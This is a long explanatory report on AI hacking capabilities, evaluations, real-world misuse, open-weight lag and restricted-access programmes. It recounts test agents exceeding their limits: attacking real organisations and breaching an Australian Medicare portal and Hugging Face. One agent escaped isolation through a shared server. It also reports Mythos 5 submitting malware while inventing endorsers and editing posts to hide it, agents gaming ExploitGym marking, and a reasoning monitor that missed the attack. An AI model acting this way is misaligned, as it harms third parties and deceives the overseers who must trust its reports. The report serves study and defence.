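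The stronger models that followed have mostly been evaluated on newer tests. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 matches or beats Mythos 5 across the company's internal tests. It is also well ahead of Claude Opus 5 on the Firefox test and on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exploit-building tasks. By July 2026, OpenAI's models had between them solved 700 of those tasks at least once, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). This measure is more generous than a single model's success rate on a single attempt. Because newer models have come out since April, the April figures are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now.

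### Why a score can be too high or too low

The simulated networks were easier to attack than most real ones. They had no security staff to stop the agent, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. AISI plans to add active defenders, partly because undefended networks will soon be too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models.

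Giving an agent source code during a test can also make it look more dangerous than it is. Attackers can read the code of Firefox or wolfSSL just as evaluators can, but a hospital's or a bank's own software is usually private. Keeping code private is weaker protection than it sounds, however. As described below, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government server through its public web interface, without an account or password.

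Test results can overstate or understate an agent's abilities, depending on how much human help it gets. People reviewed Chai's findings before anyone called them vulnerabilities, so its record does not show what the agents would achieve alone. In AISI's network tests the agent worked alone, but a skilled attacker could have helped it past the office computers where it got stuck in Cooling Tower.

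Small budgets lower scores on these tests, as they did on CryptanalysisBench. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its networks, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. A criminal group or a government that expected a large reward could pay for more.

Evaluators also switch off misuse filters, the systems that detect and block harmful requests, to measure the most a model can do. The resulting score overstates the danger from ordinary customers, who get the model with its filters on. It is more accurate for organisations with special access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to approved organisations without the filters built into Claude Fable 5, the version on general sale.

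Finally, the marking can be wrong. OpenAI says some ExploitGym tasks may have no known solution, so failing one doesn't necessarily show that an agent is weak. In July 2026 its agents also obtained many answers by cheating. The benchmark's published marking system checks that an agent used the intended vulnerability, but OpenAI's own version checked only the answer, so an agent could get full marks without building the exploit. The same agents broke into real companies' systems in search of answers, so even an inflated score may have understated how dangerous they were.

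### When the tests attacked real systems

In July 2026 AISI did 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not all independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used.

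In the most serious case, the agent apparently mistook an open-source project for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and invented people to vouch for the code. When somebody warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases the outcome depended on people being alert rather than on any technical barrier.

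AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had not limited which sites they could reach, although it did in all its other evaluations. It also had not told them to leave outsiders alone. The runs had no live monitoring, so the activity continued for about three days until unusual traffic set off a general security alarm. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was most surprised by the lack of network restrictions. Given that lack and the fact that the filters were off, Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

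In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

The Medicare breach happened on June 19, 2026, while an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, not during a hacking exercise. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

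OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing past runs, but did not tell the Australian agency responsible until September 10, 83 days after the break-in. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw the message a day and a half later. The agent had lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response.

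Two other cases show that telling an agent to stay offline, or trying to isolate it, is not enough. During OpenAI's ExploitGym tests in July 2026, agents on supposedly isolated machines reached the internet through a shared internal server that supplied software packages. They also used the server to exchange messages, and then broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. OpenAI says one of its teams had noticed the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this activity was, and testing resumed.

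Anthropic had four cases of its own, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. The agents were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic (2026) reports that in one case Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records.

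The table lists the protection missing in each case. All four also ran without the safeguards the developers put on their public models.

| Case | Missing protection | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Limits on internet access, rules about real targets, live monitoring | Security alarm after about three days |
| OpenAI and Medicare, June 2026 | A barrier to unauthorised access, prompt detection | Review of past runs, within eight weeks |
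| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Isolation from a shared server with internet access | Security alarm 11 days after agents regained internet access |
| Anthropic, four cases | A working internet block, a list of permitted targets | Reviews of past runs, about seven months later for the oldest |

Searching transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute for watching a test while it runs. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases, which the company found only after identifying more runs with internet access. In September 2026, the research lab Transluce independently found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' internet use at the time.

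Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four cases, which is probably the most important lesson for evaluators. But isolation can fail, as OpenAI's did, so the agent's behaviour matters too. Anthropic at first attributed the attacks mainly to operational mistakes, because the agents kept writing that they were in a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence to the contrary. When researchers replayed the case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

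In a simulated repeat of one such exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the original attacks. New monitors that can block an action as it happens did so reliably. A different monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

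AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter network limits to its hacking tests, and its staff must justify internet access each time. This will make the tests somewhat less realistic, since real attackers can use the whole internet. AISI wanted open access so that agents could fetch their tools, and a list of approved download sites would preserve most of that benefit.

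## Estimating how much an agent would help an attacker

Test scores measure what an agent can do, but the risk of releasing it also depends on how much it would add to what attackers can already do with existing tools. Security researchers call this addition uplift. If a free program already writes convincing phishing emails, a new agent that writes equally good ones provides no uplift. An agent's uplift also falls when a competitor releases an equally capable one.

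### Measuring uplift

The most direct method is a trial in which two groups attempt the same attack, one with the model and one without. Some companies base safety thresholds on such trials. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one threshold that applies when a model gives "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. The company never defines "material", so two people could agree on a trial's result and still disagree about whether the model had met the threshold.

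*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind on penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired 40 people by experience and gave one member of each pair an agent running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical simulated network, and each finding earned one to eight points depending on its severity. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

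| | People without AI (20) | People with the agent (20) | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got into the internal network | 3 | 13 | No |

The agent alone found many weaknesses on the machines that faced the internet, but it never got beyond those machines. When people worked with it, they stepped in about seven times an hour, most often to tell it what to do next. The best individual score, 158, still came from someone working without AI.

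This trial compared having an agent with having none, but a developer deciding on a release needs to compare the new model with the best one that attackers can already get. These comparisons differ greatly in practice, since 95% of the penetration testers in a survey by Yu and colleagues already used such tools. The trial also gives little information about beginners, because every participant without AI broke into at least one exposed machine.

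Even a well-run trial measures success at a task, not harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates harm by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In an invented example, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. If an agent doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 7.5%, the two changes together triple the expected damage to $30 million.

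Murray and colleagues applied this method to nine kinds of attack. In seven of them, the AI systems of 2025 increased the expected damage, but they did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the nine attacks, and language models acting as experts made the other estimates. The human experts also disagreed far more about the number of attackers and attempts than about the chance of success.

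### What a novice, a criminal group and a state would gain

A novice mainly lacks skill, and an agent can supply much of it. The UK's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model took over a simulated company network, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts without human help. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven. But a novice would still have to first get into the network, choose a victim worth robbing, avoid being traced and turn stolen data into money. A novice would also struggle to notice when the agent is wrong.

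A criminal group already has some skill, so an agent mostly saves it labour and time. Stealing access to an AI service can also remove much of the cost. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole victims' AI keys (codes that give a program access to a paid AI service) and ran their attacks at the victims' expense. The group still has to extort payment or find a buyer, stay out of prison, and replace its accounts when the developer closes them.

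A state spy service has skilled staff and money, but never enough experts for every target it would like to watch. An agent lets the same staff cover more targets and replace their tools faster. Well-defended targets remain difficult. Secrecy also becomes harder if the service uses a foreign company's model, because the company then has a record of its work. The service could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model would be weaker.

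### Why cryptanalysis favours a state

An agent that can do cryptanalysis would probably help a novice only a little. Fluri and colleagues got their results with off-the-shelf agents and modest budgets, so the skill needed to start is falling. But reading somebody's messages also requires a copy of the encrypted traffic, which few novices can intercept. A novice who found a theoretical attack also could not tell whether it was correct.

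Criminals face the same difficulty and have easier alternatives. In the cases Anthropic describes, criminals used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing, none of which requires breaking a cipher. Cryptocurrency is the main exception, because anyone who can forge an owner's signature can take the coins directly.

Money can still be an obstacle. Factoring one 1024-bit RSA key at the speed of the September 2026 record would take about 900 GPU-years by the rough formula used earlier, which comes to about $16 million if each GPU rents for $2 an hour. Google DeepMind's method should reduce the cost, but a criminal would still need a very valuable key to make a profit, while a state could treat the cost as an ordinary intelligence expense.

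A state may also hold years of recorded traffic. A new attack could decrypt that whole archive at once if the traffic was encrypted with the broken scheme and the attack is fast enough to run. The main obstacle for a state has been the shortage of specialists who can find such attacks, and an agent relieves that shortage.

Victims would probably never find out, because a state would decrypt a recording on its own computers and leave no trace on anyone else's. The lack of documented cases is therefore almost no evidence that states aren't doing this.

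### What attackers have done so far

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic reported intrusions in which people used its model but still directed the work closely. That November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described what the company believes is the first documented case of an agent carrying out a large-scale attack mostly by itself. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, while the agent did most of the work between those steps.

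Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the volume and timing of requests, which at peak arrived several times a second, faster than a person could type them. That is good evidence of automation, but the percentage depends on what one counts. In Anthropic's two worked examples, the agent ran for hours while people spent minutes reviewing its results, so the human share measured by time was about 4%. Neither figure includes the skilled work people did to build the software that directed the agent. The agent also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything.

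By September 2026, Anthropic had documented criminals, students and a lone activist using similar methods. The table lists the main hacking cases it documented. Apart from the first row, they date from December 2025 to August 2026.

| Attacker, as Anthropic describes it | Targets | Work done by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, September 2025 | About 30 organisations, a handful breached | 80–90% of tactical work |
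| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Much of the operation, with a person choosing each target |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | Many companies, including a software provider and about 200 of its customers | Nearly all of the theft from those customers |
| Group in Changsha, China, including two students | About 50 organisations, at least three breached | Round-the-clock search for new flaws |
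| One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, mostly political, at least 14 breached | Scouting, code review and checking of results |

The Russian group's agents watched for security products that detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until those products missed it. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In Changsha, one automated search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though the group had not confirmed them all.

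Google's reports show a similar progression. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described malware that used AI to change its own behaviour while running. The February 2026 edition reported productivity gains in scouting, deception and malware development. The May 11, 2026 edition described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login step of a popular administration tool, but only for someone who already had a valid password.

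Google was highly confident that AI played a role because the exploit's code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. This is convincing evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. The attack may never have worked at scale. Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably hindered it.

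OpenAI's account is more restrained. IT Brew (2025) reported that the company saw no evidence that its models gave attackers novel offensive abilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, including those used for scams and propaganda as well as hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) stressed that attackers combine AI with ordinary tools and may use several companies' models in one operation.

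OpenAI's view conflicts less with Anthropic's than it may seem to. Anthropic also says that the 2025 campaign relied on standard hacking tools and that its 2026 cases involved familiar kinds of attack. The changes were in the speed of the attacks and the number of people they required.

Readers have several reasons to treat these accounts with care. In its November 2025 report, Anthropic named no victims, published no technical traces for outsiders to check, and did not explain how it had linked the group to the Chinese state. It also used the report to argue that defenders need Claude, which it sells. The September 2026 report is easier to check because it lists some of the attackers' domains and tools, and Microsoft had separately described one of the Russian group's methods in July. However, Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like.

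Anthropic's cases show convincingly that an agent can replace much of a team, but they are weaker evidence that it can replace training. One of the Changsha students had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic's conclusion that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers" therefore goes further than its evidence. In a separate study of 832 banned accounts, published in June 2026, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out by how well they organised their agents, which is itself a skill. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the 832 accounts had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware.

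The record could also understate the problem. A developer can see only what happens on its own service, which excludes open-weight models running on attackers' machines. Anthropic found malicious hacking only with its less capable models, and none with Mythos or Fable. This may mean that restricted access and misuse filters work, or that the attackers who got through were better at hiding.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

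The best argument that agents favor defenders is that defenders can search first. A company can run an agent on its private code before anyone else sees the program, then fix the flaws it finds. Google already uses one agent, Big Sleep, to look for flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without early access to Mythos Preview, described earlier, suggests that such a head start helps.

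Defenders who search first can still miss flaws, though. Chai found two serious flaws in wolfSSL that an audit with Mythos had missed, and an attacker using different software around the same model might also find what defenders missed. Unlike criminals, defenders also have to keep their agents within the limits of what they are permitted to attack. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people with an agent strayed onto machines they had no permission to attack, compared with two of the 20 without. For a company testing a live network, that could mean an outage or a lawsuit.

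After the search, patches still have to reach users, and Anthropic has seen criminals race to exploit newly patched flaws before that happens. Agents make users who haven't installed the patch more attractive targets. In the earlier example, 150 of the company's 3,000 dental-practice customers might never install it. If one practice's records are worth $300 to a thief and a skilled person's time costs $500 per break-in, the thief leaves them alone. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported on December 9, 2026, that a successful attack cost about $42 in AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later version of Moonshot's model. At that price, all 150 practices become worth robbing. A real attack could cost more, since AISI's agents start inside the network, but agents are removing the labour cost that used to protect small victims.

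Better code would not stop many of these attacks. Most of the intrusions by ShinyHunters affiliates began with stolen passwords or access keys. Defenders can use agents to search their own public files for leaked keys, as the criminals do, but they also need ordinary precautions such as replacing old credentials. LLM Wiki's online summary *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* argues that defenders who get these basics right and use AI themselves keep an advantage, because they decide how their network is built.

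Much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different victims. A browser maker with its own security team and automatic updates can plausibly find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them. A clinic with old equipment and one part-time technician cannot, so an agent that helps attackers and defenders equally will leave it worse off. To judge the overall effect of a release, a developer therefore has to estimate how many of the potential victims are like the clinic.

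### The argument that others will catch up anyway

Some people argue that withholding a capable model is futile because somebody else will soon publish one as good. If they are right, withholding it would deprive honest users without protecting anyone. One way to test this argument is to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

AISI's first estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), found that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* gave a similar result the same month. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, used a combined index of security tests. The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude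 Mythos 5*, appeared on December 8, 2026.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, security tests | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
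| Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months |

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos Preview's successor on these networks (last row) and did not refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks.

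The lag varies with the task, so a single figure can mislead. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 5 months behind on AISI's short tasks and more than 7 months behind on its simulated network. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a lag of about eight months across all subjects. The gap was also wide on the hardest part of exploitation. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran an attacker's code, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

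Closed models have kept improving too. On December 2, 2026, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed AISI's most difficult simulated network. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed it.

Others do catch up, in about half a year. Whether that makes withholding an agent futile depends on how long repairs take. Firefox users get most fixes within weeks, so five months is enough for several rounds of finding and patching flaws. It's much too short for a medical device that waits years for maintenance. Replacing a broken cryptographic standard takes 10 to 20 years, so a few months would cover only the beginning of the work. Even then, those months may be valuable if defenders use them to protect their most sensitive systems.

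### How distillation and theft could shorten the lag

Developers' own choices partly determine the lag, because competitors can learn from a model they can use. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This is ordinary when the stronger model's owner agrees. Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has disrupted unauthorised distillation of Claude by seven Chinese companies, which are also its competitors. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone.

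One of these campaigns tried to copy hacking skills. According to Anthropic, Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, tried to distil Claude Fable before releasing GLM-5.3. Fable's misuse filters made the results poor, so Zhipu switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model, whose protections it considered weaker. GLM-5.3 then became the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. The timing doesn't prove that distillation was the reason, since Zhipu also does its own research.

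Filters only partly prevent a model from gaining dangerous hacking ability through distillation. Anthropic's experiments suggest that this can happen even when the copied answers contain little about hacking, because general reasoning carries over. The distilled model does not inherit the original model's safeguards. Still, the most advanced skills may be harder to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at building exploits. A plausible reason is that a model cannot learn from answers that the stronger model refused to give.

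Restricting a model makes distillation harder, since outsiders cannot collect its answers in bulk. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. If restricting a model slows competitors who would otherwise copy it, the lag measured for generally available models probably understates the lag for a restricted one.

Theft could eliminate the lag. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed, but the criminal stole working AI keys from one company. Google (2026) reported in February that it had not seen state-linked groups attack frontier models directly, but that private companies frequently tried to extract the models' abilities.

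Stolen access is much less serious than stolen weights. Someone with a stolen key still has to use the developer's service, where the developer can notice the requests and cancel the key. If the weights are stolen, the developer can't see how they are used or cut off access, and defenders might not learn that their head start has ended.

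## Deciding who gets access to a restricted model

Even if others will match a dangerous model in about half a year, its developer can use those months to let defenders work with it first. This is the reasoning behind restricted release, in which a developer gives a model only to chosen organisations or people. In 2026, Anthropic limited a whole model to about fifty organisations it had picked, while OpenAI sold its main models to everyone and gave only verified security workers the versions that refused fewer requests. By the autumn, both companies had similar tiered systems.

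### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, the programme for sharing the model, on April 7, 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the open-source nonprofit the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search their own programs and open-source software for flaws, and to run penetration tests. Partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

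Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for this work and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the preview period, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. At those prices, an agent that read 100 million tokens of code and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750 to run.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access to the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European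 Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

A week later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for the general public, and offered Glasswing partners an upgrade to Mythos 5. As recently as June 2, the company had written that it had not yet developed the safeguards such a release would need. Fable 5's filters passed risky security questions to a weaker model, and an Anthropic manager told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026) that some legitimate security work would be passed on too. Anthropic seems to have accepted imprecise filters in order to make them strong enough.

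US export controls then interrupted access to both models for about two weeks in June. In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's security abilities through other companies' security products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Anthropic made the largest change on October 6, when it expanded its trusted-access programme, which gives verified security workers abilities withheld from ordinary users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. An independent researcher with an ordinary paid plan can apply for the lowest tier, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Glasswing members move to the highest tier.

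Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens for the newest version, which also lowers the cost of the job from $3,750 in April to $1,200. Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so the main decision about access is who may use it with fewer filters.

Anthropic keeps Mythos users' prompts and answers for 30 days by default to check for misuse, and its staff review conversations that automated systems flag. Some customers are exempt because their own rules forbid outside storage. For them, Anthropic is preparing a system that runs the automated checks on data the customer stores.

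### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, published on February 5, 2026, notes that a request to find vulnerabilities in some code could come from its owner or from an attacker, so filters that blocked attackers also blocked owners. OpenAI therefore let people verify who they were in exchange for fewer refusals. Research teams that needed still more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only tier, and OpenAI offered $10 million in credits for defensive work.

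The programme grew quickly after Anthropic's announcement in April. On April 14, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for the most thoroughly vetted users, a model that refused fewer requests than GPT-5.4 and could analyse a program without its source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on May 7, at first for defenders of critical infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

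On August 10, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks and advanced vulnerability research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many requests about advanced attack techniques the models completed under each tier. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Someone approved for Blue gets help with tasks such as code review and malware analysis, but almost none with building an attack.

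The newest models are harder to get. According to OpenAI, in late November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra kept its standard safeguards for Blue users and refused fewer requests only for Red users. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval in addition to Red.

Identity checks establish who is applying for access, and login keys keep other people from taking over the account after approval. An applicant first shows a government identity document, which ties a real person to the account. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI also considers other signals, such as the state of the applicant's device. Once approved, individuals must log in with a physical security key. The secret that proves the user's identity never leaves the key, so a fake login page can't capture it and a thief can't copy it. OpenAI moved the deadline for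 existing users from September 1 to October 1.

The table shows the tiers at both companies as of late 2026. Users in every tier may test only systems they own or have permission to test.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Identity or business check |
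| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, checking patches | Identity check, physical key for individuals |
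| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests, vulnerability research | Separate approval |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations with Red | As for Red, with a newer model | Second approval, listed network addresses |

### What Glasswing found and what maintainers fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on May 22, reports that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic gave no total for how many vulnerabilities the partners had fixed.

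The record is much better for open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. The May figures for disclosures and fixes come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard Anthropic maintains (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws reported by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
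| Checked by people | 1,752 (high or critical only) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (high or critical only) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

People confirmed 94% of the flaws they checked by November, so the models raise few false alarms, but the models are less reliable about severity. By May, people had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and they agreed that only 62% were high or critical. The confirmed total also includes previously reported flaws and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix.

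Not every flaw goes through all the stages. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them. It had apparently not yet reported about 4,100 of the confirmed flaws, which it attributes to a lack of capacity.

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the reported flaws by November. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes: most reports were recent, some fixes go unannounced, and maintainers were overloaded. Several maintainers had asked the company to slow down. By November, the recency of the reports was a much weaker explanation. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by May 22, about 970 of those early reports would still lack a known fix more than five months later. The true number could be lower, because the November update removed many duplicates from the count of reports,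 according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

### What a six- or twelve-month head start buys

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The dashboard makes it possible to estimate how many open-source flaws would still be open by then. The calculation rests on five assumptions:

1. Maintainers learn of all 5,087 flaws on the first day, and nobody reports any more.
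2. All 5,087 flaws are real.
3. Maintainers fix 99 a month. This is the average between May 22 and November 2, when the number of fixes rose by 532 in 164 days.
4. Each fix protects every user immediately.
5. Attackers can find none of the flaws during the head start and all of the remaining ones when it ends.

| Head start | Fixed | Still open | Still open if fixing were five times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
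| 6 months | 594 | 4,493 (88%) | 2,117 (42%) |
| 12 months | 1,188 | 3,899 (77%) | 0 |

At the observed rate, maintainers would need more than four years to finish fixing the flaws. They would fix another 594 if their head start were doubled from six months to twelve, but another 2,376 within the original six months if they worked five times faster.

The first and fourth assumptions make the result look too good. Anthropic reported new flaws much faster than maintainers fixed old ones, so the number of reported but unfixed flaws rose from about 1,500 in May to about 4,460 in November. Many users also install patches late or never.

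Other assumptions make it look worse than it is. Some of the unchecked reports are surely false alarms, and Anthropic's count misses some fixes. Attackers would not find every flaw, and many they did find would be of little use to them. Maintainers also tend to fix the worst flaws first. By May 22 they had fixed about 14% of the reported flaws rated high or critical, compared with about 2% of the rest. The flaws still open at the end would therefore be less dangerous on average than those already fixed.

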